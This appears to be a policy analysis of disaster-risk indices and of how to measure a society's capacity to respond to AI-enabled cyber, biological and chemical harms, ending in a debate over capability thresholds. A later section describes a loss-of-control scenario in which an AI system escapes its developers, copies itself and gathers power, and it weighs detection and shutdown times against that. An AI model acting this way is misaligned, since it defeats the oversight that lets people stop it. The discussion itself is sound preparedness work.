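The WorldRiskIndex covers only natural hazards and the effects of climate change. It began in 2011 at the United Nations University with 27 indicators, according to BTAA, an alliance of American universities that catalogues the data. Atwii, Sandvik and colleagues (2022), in *WorldRiskReport 2022*, introduced a completely revised version, with about 100 indicators. Bündnis Entwicklung Hilft, the alliance of German aid organisations that publishes the index, gives the current formula, which now covers 193 countries:

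WorldRiskIndex = √(exposure × vulnerability)

Vulnerability is itself a geometric average of three parts:

vulnerability = ∛(susceptibility × lack of coping capacity × lack of adaptive capacity)

Susceptibility covers conditions such as poverty and poor housing. The separate score for adaptive capacity is an advantage over INFORM for studying slow harms, because a country may be good at rescuing flood victims but bad at moving homes out of the flood plain.

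The revision changed the ranking considerably. Many island states lost their places at the top, partly because the index now counts the number of people at risk as well as their share of the population, as PreventionWeb's *WorldRiskReport 2022* (2022) explains. Suppose one cyclone threatens all 300,000 people on an island and another threatens 3 million people in a country of 100 million. The island is 33 times as exposed by share, but the large country is ten times as exposed by number. Countries C and D raised the same disagreement. The researchers addressed it by including both measures, as INFORM also does.

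Germany moved in the other direction, from the lowest of five risk classes to 101st in the new version, in the middle of the table, according to *Very high catastrophe risk for America and Asia* by IFHV, the institute that now develops the index. The institute cites worsening floods, heatwaves and droughts, but also new data. A regulator who had exempted countries in the lowest class would have had to start regulating Germany largely because of a recalculation.

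Countries with very different capacities can also get similar totals. According to ReliefWeb, Germany and the Democratic Republic of Congo shared 95th place in 2025. Under the formula, an exposure of 5 with a vulnerability of 10 gives the same total as an exposure of 1 with a vulnerability of 50 (invented figures). INFORM, which also counts armed conflict, rated Congo 7.7 and Germany 2.4 in 2024.

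The Philippines also ranks differently on the two indices. It ranked first on the WorldRiskIndex in 2025 with a score of 46.56, according to the Daily Guardian's *PHL tops global disaster risk index for 17th year*. It ranked 46th on INFORM's 2026 index, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines lands 46th in crisis preparedness rankings* (2026). Earthquakes and typhoons explain its WorldRiskIndex rank, because exposure makes up half of that index.

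The two indices disagree less when hazards are excluded, but they still disagree. *Health Vulnerability Index for Disaster Risk Reduction* (2019) lists the ten countries with the worst vulnerability scores on each index. Only four appear on both lists: Chad, the Central African Republic, Afghanistan and Haiti. Every country on either list is poor or war-torn, so the indices broadly agree about which parts of the world are most vulnerable, but they agree much less about how the countries rank.

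### Comparing scores with real losses

An index can be stable and well organised without predicting anything. To find out whether it predicts harm, researchers have to compare its scores with what happened in actual disasters.

In 2017, Laura Bakkensen and colleagues used regression to test whether five American indices, including SoVI, helped explain property damage, deaths and disaster declarations in the south-eastern United States. Four of the indices behaved as their theory predicted for damage, three for deaths and two for declarations. An index that helps explain one kind of harm may therefore not explain another. The result for declarations matters less, because presidents also weigh politics and insurance when they declare a disaster.

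In a 2019 paper, Samuel Rufat and colleagues tested four models of social vulnerability on a single event, Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York and New Jersey in 2012. They compared the models with applications for housing assistance, the number of affected renters, housing damage and property losses, adjusting for each area's exposure to flooding. The models were best at explaining who applied for assistance and did poorly on property losses. That makes sense, because people with expensive homes lose more money in a flood but are less likely to need public help.

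Rufat and colleagues also found that models that gave their indicators different weights, or sorted neighbourhoods into types, outperformed the standard indices, which add up equally weighted indicators.

The evidence for broad differences between countries is stronger. Birkmann, Jamshed and McMillan (2022) examined the vulnerability scores in INFORM and the WorldRiskIndex and found that the average flood, drought or storm killed 15 times as many people in highly vulnerable countries as in those with low vulnerability. This fits the earlier finding that people exposed to storms in the least developed regions were about eight times as likely to die.

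Even if vulnerable countries suffer far more deaths on average, a vulnerability score may predict individual events poorly. Suppose ten storms strike vulnerable countries, and one kills 150 people while the other nine kill nobody. Ten more storms strike less vulnerable countries and kill one person each. The vulnerable countries average 15 deaths per storm, 15 times the average elsewhere, but nine of their ten storms are less deadly than any storm in the other group. An aid agency that spreads its money across many countries can rely on the average, but a regulator can't use it to predict what one attack would do in one country.

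The test is also partly circular for INFORM, because its vulnerability score includes the number of people recently affected by natural disasters. In 2018 Haiti scored the maximum of 10 on that indicator. If such a score predicts later disasters, it may do so only because countries with many disasters continue to have them. Such a prediction can still be useful for earthquakes and storms, but it helps little with a new kind of hazard.

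### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

COVID-19 gave researchers a rare chance to test an index of capacity against an event that reached almost every country. The Global Health Security Index measures how well countries can prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative developed it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The first edition came out in October 2019, about two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed a new pneumonia.

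Researchers used public documents to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, such as whether the country had a plan for epidemics and had tested it. They grouped the answers into six categories and took a weighted arithmetic average. The United States scored highest, with 83.5 out of 100, compared with a world average of 40.2.

| Category | Weight | US score | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
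| Prevention | 16.3% | 83.1 | 13.5 |
| Detection and reporting | 19.2% | 98.2 | 18.9 |
| Rapid response | 19.2% | 79.7 | 15.3 |
| Health system | 16.7% | 73.8 | 12.3 |
| Compliance with international norms | 15.8% | 85.3 | 13.5 |
| Risk environment | 12.8% | 78.2 | 10.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 83.5 |

The weights made little difference in this case, since equal weights would have given 83.1. The second edition, in 2021, used equal weights and more questions, and again ranked the United States first, with 75.9.

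The total concealed at least one serious weakness. The United States scored 25.3 on access to health care and ranked 175th. Because the index uses arithmetic averages, strong laboratories could offset this weakness in the total score. They may not offset it in a real epidemic, because laboratories can't test people who avoid doctors for fear of the bill.

In February 2020, Donald Trump held up a chart of the ranking at a press conference as evidence that the United States was well prepared. By the end of the year, the country had recorded about 350,000 COVID-19 deaths, more than any other.

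#### The case against the index

In 2020, Enoch Abbey and colleagues compared the index with early rankings of the rich OECD countries by cases, deaths, recoveries and testing. They found that it had overestimated how prepared some high-scoring countries were and underestimated some lower-scoring ones. Tess Aitken and colleagues reported the same year that countries with higher scores had more cases and deaths, when one would expect fewer.

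A larger study in *The Lancet* in 2022 covered 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjusting for age and several other factors that governments couldn't quickly change, it found no meaningful link between the index and infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust predicted infection rates better. Fewer people caught the virus in countries with less corruption and more trust in government and other people. The researchers estimated that the world would have had about 40% fewer infections if trust between people everywhere had matched that in countries near the top of the scale, such as Denmark. That estimate assumes that trust caused the difference, which a comparison of countries can't establish.

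#### The reply

Defenders of the index argued that the early studies had measured the wrong outcome. A country with good laboratories and death records finds more of its COVID-19 deaths, so better detection can raise the recorded number. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that India had about 4.7 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, roughly ten times its official COVID-19 toll. Countries with high scores also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far deadlier for old people.

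Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop the index, tried to correct for both problems in 2023. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, which don't depend on whether anyone tested the victims. To allow for age, they calculated

comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected from the country's age structure

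The expected number of deaths comes from applying one reference country's death rates at each age to every other country's population. Suppose the reference rates are 10 deaths per 1,000 people aged 65 or over and 0.1 per 1,000 younger people. The table compares two invented countries, each with 10 million people.

| | People aged 65 or over | Expected deaths | Excess deaths | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
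| Older country | 2 million | 20,000 + 800 = 20,800 | 20,800 | 1.0 |
| Younger country | 400,000 | 4,000 + 960 = 4,960 | 9,920 | 2.0 |

The younger country had fewer than half as many deaths but did twice as badly for its age structure.

Using this measure and adjusting for income, Ledesma and colleagues found that higher overall scores went with lower mortality, as did higher scores for prevention, detection and response taken separately. The correction matters because comparing recorded deaths between Denmark and India without it would favour India for the wrong reason.

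But the result depended on whose estimates of excess deaths the researchers used. Theirs came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. When they switched to estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, the link disappeared. Many poor countries lack complete death records, so all three sets of estimates come partly from statistical models. A model that fills these gaps using other facts about a country, such as the quality of its health care, could create some of the link the researchers were looking for.

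Adjusting for age doesn't settle the dispute either, because the *Lancet* study did so and still found no link. The most reasonable conclusion is that the index contains some information about how countries fared, but the relationship is too weak or too hard to measure to predict one country's death rate from its score.

The index's developers also point out that it measures what a country is able to do, and that political leaders may not do it. This is a fair defence of the index as a list of resources, but a measure of ability is less suitable for a harm threshold, because harm depends on what people actually do. The same difficulty arose with CNAS's definition of a catastrophe, which includes crises that a government mismanages.

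#### Newer work

*Shocks and health care in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Castro, Ponmattam and FitzGerald, 2025) used two of INFORM's coping scores to sort countries into four groups. It treated access to health care as a sign of a resilient health system and governance as a sign of trust in government. Past shocks generally did the most harm where both were weak, as in Haiti. But good access to health care wasn't enough to protect a country during the pandemic, as in Brazil and Mexico, where access was relatively good but governance was weak.

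This agrees with the *Lancet* study on the importance of trust, though the evidence is weaker. Castro and colleagues chose many of their examples from the literature, and they split countries at the median score, so about half will always count as weak, even if every country improves.

Other researchers have made their tools more specific. *The dynamic preparedness metric* (2025) describes an index for 196 states that gives separate results for five types of disease. The type with the greatest risk differed between regions, which a single score for "health emergencies" would not have shown. In the WHO's African region, the greatest risk was from diarrhoeal disease.

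The WHO's Strategic Tool for Assessing Risks (STAR) also scores each hazard separately, by adding up likelihood, severity, vulnerability and coping capacity. *Assessing the correlation between STAR health risk forecasts with actual health emergencies* (2026) sets out to compare three years of these forecasts with real emergencies in West and Central Africa. This is a better kind of test than looking back at a single pandemic, because the forecasts were made before the emergencies and there were many emergencies to compare. But STAR mostly sorts hazards into risk categories and doesn't predict how many people will fall ill, so a hospital couldn't use even perfectly accurate forecasts to work out how many beds it needs.

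### Rankings, gaps and cut-offs

Despite their faults, these indices are good at showing where to look for problems. In Haiti's 2018 profile, governance and access to health care were the weakest areas of coping capacity. INFORM found that coping capacity had improved worldwide over ten years, but that growing exposure and vulnerability had outweighed the improvement. A government or aid agency can act on findings like these even if the scores are off by a few tenths of a point.

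The people who build such tools often recommend this kind of use. The Compound Risk Monitor tracks several kinds of risk by country, and its *Methodology* calls it a "flagging system". The *Methodology* warns against treating the results as precise projections of severity and tells readers to do more detailed analysis before making decisions.

A rough ranking can even support a law that only distributes help. In 2022, Congress told FEMA to use an index of natural hazard risk to choose areas that would get extra support for projects to reduce future damage. FEMA named the first 483 areas in September 2023. If the index ranks two similar areas in the wrong order, one of them unfairly misses some funding, but the error isn't disastrous.

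A cut-off that triggers a duty needs much more precision. Suppose a law required AI developers to apply extra safeguards in every country with an INFORM score of 5.0 or more. In the 2024 audit, eight countries had ranges that included scores above and below 5.0: Azerbaijan, the Republic of Congo, Ecuador, Egypt, Mexico, Peru, Turkey and Ukraine. Whether the law applied to them could depend on how statisticians filled in missing data.

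The version of the index would matter too. INFORM's 2024 report gave Mexico a score of 4.9 and Honduras 4.8. Castro and colleagues report 5.5 and 5.6 for the same year, possibly because INFORM revises its data twice a year. Both countries would be exempt under the first set of scores and covered under the second.

Official risk classes are no steadier. In mid-2025 the Philippines had an INFORM score of 5.2, which counted as "high" risk, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines 2nd Worst in Region for Crisis Preparedness*. In 2026 its score rose to 5.3, but its class fell to "medium", most likely because INFORM moved the boundary between the classes. Such a change is harmless in a table for aid workers, but if a law tied duties to these classes, it would remove a duty from a country whose measured risk had risen.

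Legislators could avoid some of these problems by naming one edition of the index and fixing the boundaries. But the data would then go out of date as hospitals opened and closed. Governments would also gain a reason to influence the score, particularly where it depends on their own reports.

Specifying which edition of the index to use also wouldn't give its score a unit, which a capacity-relative rule needs to compare harm with capacity. For example, a score of 7.4 can't be compared with 10,000 patients. The studies of crowded hospitals during COVID-19 were more useful because they related deaths to occupied beds, which a hospital can count. An index designed for AI risks would need similar quantities, such as the number of computers technicians can restore in a week.

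To justify a numerical cut-off, researchers would have to fix it in advance and then count its errors over many later events. The errors would be countries above the cut-off that coped well and countries below it that were overwhelmed. Lowering the cut-off would include more of the countries that would be overwhelmed, but it would also impose the duty on more that would cope well. No study of the four indices has measured these errors for attacks involving AI, and there have been too few such attacks to measure them.

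## Measuring capacity to respond to AI harms

Capacity to respond is easiest to measure for cyberattacks, because security researchers can count the computers that still lack an urgent software fix. It is harder to measure for biological attacks, and there is hardly anything to count yet for AI systems that escape human control. Gandhi and colleagues developed a framework for assessing how well a country could deal with cyber, chemical and biological risks from AI, but when they tried it on Australia, they could not tell whether the country had enough capacity.

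### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

Developers test their models in detail but seldom examine the societies that will use them. Some researchers call this the "context gap". Gandhi and colleagues designed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework (SCAF) to narrow it. SCAF uses the same indicator method as indices such as INFORM. An assessor chooses a country and a type of attack, then gathers indicators from statistics, experts or questionnaires for officials. The table shows the main indicators that Gandhi and colleagues suggest.

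| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability | Reliance on online services; number and severity of past attacks | Hospital beds per person; general health; crowding and travel; extremist groups; access to weapons materials and expertise |
| Coping capacity | Incident response teams; number of security professionals; share of users who install patches | Emergency plans; disease surveillance; stockpiles of medicines; trained responders |
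| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; safer software design; security rules for critical infrastructure | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term health planning; public preparedness |

National income, state strength, and democracy and peace count towards vulnerability to both kinds of attack. SCAF's separate columns improve on INFORM's single coping score, but they are still broad. A nerve gas attack and an epidemic fall in the same column, although they require different medicines on very different timescales.

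Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers use the results before releasing a model. If a country's defences against cyberattacks are weak, a developer might run different tests on the model or make it refuse more requests. A developer could also vary its safeguards by country. SCAF has no formula for turning an assessment into a capability threshold, so these decisions remain matters of judgement.

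Varying safeguards by country would work poorly for cyberattacks, because attackers and victims are often in different countries. If a developer relaxed a model's refusals in a well-defended country, a criminal there could use the model to attack a hospital in a poorly defended one. The approach makes more sense for attacks that have to happen near the attacker, such as the release of a toxic chemical.

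### The Australian trial

Gandhi and colleagues chose Australia because they knew its AI policy and expected to find public data, but they struggled to find up-to-date figures and found no cybersecurity index with useful detail. The table shows some of their results.

| Measure | Australia | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5 | OECD average 4.6 |
| Health system, Global Health Security Index | 72.2% | 5th in the world |
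| Supplies for health emergencies, same index | 61.1% | 15th in the world |
| Businesses with at least ten employees that had a cyber incident | 30.5% | OECD average 19.5% |
| Government bodies that met cybersecurity requirements in 2024 | 15% | None given |
| Software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code | 1.8 million | 19th in the world |
| Share of users who install patches | No figure | None given |

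They sensibly did not combine these results into an overall score, since such scores can easily hide a serious weakness. Their main difficulty was the lack of a baseline. They had neither defined how much capacity would be enough nor collected the same data for other countries.

Many of their figures were rankings, which can't fill that gap because a country can outrank almost every other and still lack a basic safeguard. Australia came second in the world for its oversight of risky biological research, but it scored only 50% and did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

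The results also conflict. Australia ranks fifth for its health system but has little more than half the OECD average number of hospital beds. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of Australian government bodies met the government's own requirements.

Some of the indicators are weak measures of response capacity. Gandhi and colleagues use the number of developers on GitHub as a proxy for the number of security professionals, but most programmers have never restored a hacked network. A high rate of reported cyber incidents could mean that Australian firms suffer more attacks or notice more of them. In the trial, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, graded the country's plan for chemical, biological and nuclear emergencies B- against a NATO standard. Even a good plan may go unrehearsed. In a survey of six Queensland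 hospitals, only two had held chemical or biological training in the previous year.

Coping capacity overlaps with adaptive capacity as well as with vulnerability. Australia's score of 100% for communicating risks to the public appears under both coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet justified their choice of indicators, that a single assessment can't show change over time, and that the communities at risk should help decide what to measure.

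The trial produced a useful list of areas to improve, including medical stockpiles, DNA screening, emergency training and government cybersecurity. To judge whether Australia could cope with a particular attack, an analyst would have to convert the indicators into quantities. At 2.5 beds per 1,000 people, a city of one million has 2,500 hospital beds. If patients already occupy 90% of them (an invented figure), 250 are free. An attack that sent 400 people to hospital at once would leave the city 150 beds short, even with enough staff and antidotes.

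### Counting patches

For a flaw in widely used software, the closest equivalent to free hospital beds is the ability to install a patch. Technicians have to find out whether their systems run the software, then obtain, test and install the patch. Scanning companies can track their progress by contacting machines over the internet and reading the software's version number.

Shadowserver (2025), a non-profit organisation that runs such scans, tracked a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a product that manages traffic to company networks. Attackers were already exploiting it. The number of unpatched systems fell from 28,200 to 12,400 in about three days in August 2025:

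(28,200 − 12,400) ÷ 3 ≈ 5,300 systems a day

This is close to a direct measure of response capacity, because it covers one kind of harm over a stated period. The scans also showed that Europe was patching faster than North America.

At the same speed, technicians would have finished in another two and a half days. But SANS, a security training organisation, examined scans for many flaws and found that the number of vulnerable systems usually falls in a roughly straight line and then levels off. The last few systems may stay vulnerable for a long time, and attackers can search for them. A measure of patching speed therefore needs to be paired with the share of systems still unpatched after, say, a month.

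Even very fast patching may come too late if technicians wait for a flaw to be announced, because attackers may already be exploiting it. Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* quotes figures from the security company VulnCheck on flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In the first half of 2026, 23% of these flaws showed signs of exploitation on or before the day they were published, compared with 29% in 2025.

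An assessor also needs to know how long it takes to restore a system from backups, because a patch keeps new attackers out but doesn't decrypt files. In spring 2026, criminals carried out ransomware attacks through a flaw in cPanel, software that companies use to manage websites. The number of hacked machines attacking others fell from 44,000 on 30 April to 3,540 on 3 May, according to webhosting.today (2026). On 4 May, however, researchers could still see 8,859 machines with files that carried the ransomware's label.

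### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that AI had helped find. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in.

The security company Modat had scanned the internet the day before and counted 4.38 million PHP services, 79% of which used versions too old to receive official fixes (*Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Owners of the outdated services could not just install the new patch. They would have to move to a newer version of PHP, which can break old websites, or pay someone else for a fix.

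Owners of newer versions had also been slow to update. Modat's figures for the four supported versions give

(27,316 + 23,715 + 50,770 + 22,171) ÷ 897,379 ≈ 14%

as the share that ran the latest release, 26 days after it came out. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* reports a higher share, about 30%, for WordPress websites with a visible version number. The two scans covered different websites at different times.

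Both figures may be too low. SANS warns that scans can miss security fixes that some suppliers add to old software without changing its version number. Modat also looked for a routine release, and people may update faster in an emergency.

Few people were available to write the fixes. The PHP Foundation, which oversees the language, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. The number of people writing fixes matters because even thousands of technicians can do little until someone writes a patch for them to install.

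The first known attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the patches (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). On the day the patches were released, many operators first had to work out whether they used PHP at all, and then how to tell whether the fix had worked (InfoQ, 2026, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*).

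Kelly (2026) reported in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* that security agencies advised organisations to patch immediately or take their systems offline. Many went offline. Finland suspended all its public-facing online government services, and the Netherlands suspended DigiD, its public-services login system, according to Hayashi (2026) in Japan's ITmedia. The Wikimedia Foundation shut down some systems until it could patch them safely, and some readers briefly lost access to parts of Wikipedia, according to Alion (2026) in Taiwan's yam News. Wikimedia finished its emergency work about ten and a half hours after the scheduled release of the patches, according to EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026).

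By the afternoon of 26 October, nobody had reported mass exploitation of PHP2Shell. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses in 70 countries. The confirmed successes were on decoy servers, which a researcher had deliberately set up to make the attack easier. One security firm had built a more reliable attack but not released it.

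If response capacity is measured by how many systems technicians could patch within a day, the emergency almost certainly exceeded it. Yet the feared wave of attacks had not come. The flaws may have been hard to exploit on ordinary servers, and the shutdowns may have protected some of the most attractive targets. Some successful attacks may also have gone unnoticed. An analyst therefore can't use a shortage of patching capacity alone to predict how much harm will follow.

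The shutdowns were also a form of response capacity. They let Finland protect its servers within hours, but they deprived its citizens of online services. How long a country can keep services offline depends on whether people can still get what they need by phone, on paper or in person, which neither Modat's scan nor SCAF's suggested indicators measure.

### When the response causes harm

The following month brought several large failures in the United States. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list the main ones:

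- On 11 November, Microsoft's email and workplace services failed, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix that the company had begun installing over the summer.
- On 13 November, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours.
- On 16 November, a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase.
- On 17 November, an internal update disrupted some of Apple's services, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost a network that it uses for classified messages.

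Investigators found no common cause, and neither the government nor the companies had evidence of a cyberattack. However, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to patching after the PHP alert, saying it had caused some systems to "not come back up". The NSA cited scheduled routine maintenance, which normally includes patching, so both accounts could be true. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that banks also blamed hurried repairs of flaws found by AI.

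Patching was not the main cause of every outage. Microsoft had begun installing its faulty fix months before the PHP alert and ruled out AI as the cause. But the NSA's outage illustrates a problem with measuring capacity by speed. Former security officials quoted in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime.

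A useful measure of patching would count the computers that were both patched and working after a stated time. Suppose two agencies have 1,000 computers each. The first patches all of them in a day, but 50 fail to restart. The second tests the patch for a week before installing it, and all of its computers restart. The first agency patched faster, but it may have done itself more harm unless attackers were likely to strike that week.

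Gandhi and colleagues mention a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which disrupted banks, airlines, police and media in Australia and cost more than A$1 billion. CrowdStrike's product was meant to protect computers, so an assessor could easily have counted it as part of Australia's coping capacity.

### Biological attacks

For an infectious disease, the earliest useful measure is the time between the first infection and its detection. Suppose an outbreak starts with 10 cases and doubles every four days. There are 80 cases if doctors detect it on day 12, and 1,280 if they detect it on day 28. If one case in five needs a hospital bed, the later detection means 256 beds are needed instead of 16, just above the 250 free beds in the Australian example.

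Public health agencies in several countries already use a target of this kind, known as 7-1-7. They aim to detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one more day, and complete the first steps of the response within another seven days. SCAF's figures for Australia are less direct. The trial includes the country's 100% score for real-time surveillance and reporting on the Global Health Security Index, but no number of days for any actual outbreak.

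The second measure is how many doses of a vaccine or drug a country can supply, and when. Suppose that a country has 200,000 doses in stock and can make 50,000 a week, starting ten weeks after an attack. After 20 weeks it will have supplied

200,000 + (10 × 50,000) = 700,000 doses

The delay can matter more than the weekly output. Britain authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome, which was unusually fast for a new vaccine but too late for the first wave. A stockpile avoids this delay if it contains something that works against the disease. The Australian trial cites a warning that the country's stockpiles are "generally too small", but doesn't report how many doses they hold or how many people they should cover.

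The third measure is hospital surge, the number of extra patients that hospitals can treat. English hospitals showed in 2020 that this number can grow quickly, but only if there are enough staff. Hospital surge and antidotes already in the area matter most in a chemical attack, because patients can't wait ten weeks for a factory to start work.

Public health agencies can measure all three in natural outbreaks and exercises. These are imperfect substitutes for an attack, since an attacker might release a disease in several cities at once. Even if health officials in the first city detected it quickly, hospitals elsewhere could have little time to prepare.

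### Loss of control

Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control over AI systems but left it out because the definitions needed to measure capacity were still underdeveloped. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe the main scenario, in which an AI system evades its creators' control, acquires resources, copies itself and gathers power.

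Two obvious measures are the time needed to detect the system and the time needed to shut it down. What matters is how these compare with the time it takes the system to spread beyond the reach of anyone who could stop it. The response succeeds only if

detection time + shutdown time < time until the system is out of reach

If a system needs six hours to copy itself to computers that its developer can't control, a team that takes a day to notice has no useful capacity to respond, however quickly it can switch off its own machines. Hospitals differ because a response that comes too late for some patients can still save others.

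Existing rules limit how long a developer can take to report an incident after discovering it, but not how long discovery can take. Zhang and colleagues report that California requires developers to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours, while New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. A developer that discovers an escaped system after ten days and reports it the next morning may therefore have met the deadline.

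China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as risks to monitor and prevent. Separate Chinese guidelines recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of AI models' inputs and outputs. Such monitoring could shorten detection time, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how quickly it works. They focus mainly on prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

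Developers could measure part of the capacity to respond through drills. They could let a harmless test program copy itself around a closed network without warning the security team, and time how long the team takes to find and stop every copy. The estimate would be optimistic, since a capable AI system might hide better than the test program. It would also cover only one company. Nobody can yet say how well a government could respond to a system running on thousands of privately owned computers in several countries.

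### How AI changes the capacity to respond

These capacities can't substitute for one another. A surgeon can't patch a web server, and a team that can repair NetScaler systems in three days may be unable to secure a PHP version that stopped receiving fixes years ago. Some resources, such as electricity, communications and public trust, help with almost any emergency, but two simultaneous emergencies may need the same generators or officials. Assessing each hazard separately would then overstate what a country can do.

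AI also changes the capacity to respond while people are trying to measure it. It can help technicians find software flaws before criminals do, as happened with PHP. Gandhi and colleagues include AI tools for detecting outbreaks and screening DNA orders among the measures that could strengthen a country in the longer term.

But every flaw found creates work for someone. Suppose that an organisation needs to install 80 patches a week and can manage 100. AI then doubles the number of flaws found but makes patching only 25% faster. The organisation now needs 160 patches a week and can install 125, so its backlog grows by

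160 − 125 = 35 patches a week

or 1,820 in a year. Its technicians are more productive than before, yet they no longer keep up.

Some evidence suggests that AI currently helps attackers more than the people who write patches. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted by Grantham-Philips and colleagues, thinks AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. Google has found that attackers also use AI to work out which flaws new patches repair, which gives everyone else less time to install the patches. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws.

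The backlog may not last, because old software contains a limited number of flaws. Discoveries could slow after a few difficult years, and computers could end up safer than before. That depends on how many new flaws programmers and AI systems introduce, and on whether anyone replaces software that no longer receives fixes.

Yearly assessments are too slow to follow such changes. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* updates its counts of vulnerable and patched services every hour and breaks them down by country, network and PHP version. A developer could use data like these to check whether defenders are keeping up after a release. It would still need a forecast beforehand, because the release may change how many flaws people find and how quickly they fix them.

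## Which rule should set the capability threshold?

Even a perfect measure of response capacity would not settle whether capacity should determine which harms count as catastrophic. For most risks, a fixed limit on harm is the better basis for a capability threshold, with earlier checks for places an attack would soon overwhelm. The case for a rule based on response capacity is strongest when harm spreads by itself, as with an epidemic or an AI system that copies itself.

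The argument for the capacity-relative rule has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Capability thresholds should single out harm that people cannot contain once it has begun.
2. Harm becomes impossible to contain when it exceeds a society's capacity to respond.
3. Developers should therefore set capability thresholds at the point where a model could help cause harm beyond that capacity.

As with any harm threshold, a developer who accepts this argument still needs a separate limit on likelihood.

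### Should thresholds cover only harm that nobody can contain?

Safeguards and delays keep a useful model from people who would not misuse it, which is a reason to save the strictest ones for mistakes that nobody can correct. If doctors and security staff can contain the harm from a model, its developer can learn from the mistake. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly argues for preventing existential risks rather than reacting to them, because nobody can learn from a failure that humanity never recovers from.

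*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) applies this thinking to AI systems that escape human control. One of its aims is to keep such incidents below the level at which a response becomes impossible. OpenAI similarly worries that fully automated AI research could create new risks faster than it can identify and reduce them with its current oversight practices.

These are good reasons to give uncontainable harm priority, but the capacity-relative rule goes further and excludes every harm that people can contain, however large. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, as a catastrophe from which recovery was possible. Europe did eventually recover, but medieval doctors could not contain the plague. If they had contained it after a tenth of Europe had died, the rule would exclude it, even though it would still have been worth preventing.

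Containment can also do harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends preparing society for the damage that emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure would cause, so that leaders are willing to order the shutdowns. If a government contains an escaped AI system by switching off data centres that hospitals rely on, patients may die as a result.

### Does exceeding capacity make harm impossible to contain?

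The answer depends on whether the harm spreads. Suppose that public health staff can trace the contacts of 500 infected people at a time. Each infected person passes the disease to an average of 0.8 others if staff trace their contacts and to 2 others if they don't (invented figures). With 400 cases, the next round of infections is 0.8 × 400 = 320, and the outbreak shrinks. With 700 cases, it is

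0.8 × 500 + 2 × 200 = 800

and the rounds after that bring 1,000, 1,400 and 2,200 cases. Exceeding capacity has turned a shrinking outbreak into a growing one. The turning point comes at 600 cases, slightly above capacity, because the staff can still make up for a small number of untraced cases.

If 700 people inhale a toxic chemical in a city that can treat 500, the other 200 are much more likely to die, but they don't poison anyone else. The shortage of treatment makes the harm worse without making it grow indefinitely, and the shortage ends when patients recover or help arrives from another city.

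Harm can also be impossible to contain without exceeding capacity, as when nerve gas kills people before an ambulance can reach them.

The premise fits loss of control best, because a team that is too slow to stop an escaping AI system has, almost by definition, failed to contain it. A threshold based on society's capacity to respond therefore makes sense for epidemics and escaped AI systems, but this argument doesn't justify one for chemical attacks or ordinary fraud.

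### Deaths in places that cope

The most obvious objection to the capacity-relative rule is that it can exclude attacks that kill many people. If an attack sends 5,000 people to hospital in a region that can treat 5,000, and 5% of them die, the attack kills 250 people. It still doesn't count as a catastrophe under the rule, because everyone gets a bed.

A supporter can reply that "not catastrophic" doesn't mean "acceptable", and that ordinary safety rules still cover the 250 deaths. Current practice offers some support for this. OpenAI deals with smaller harms through its other safety work. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes developers' duties "cumulative" with their duties under other laws. California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires developers to report a loss of control that injures even one person.

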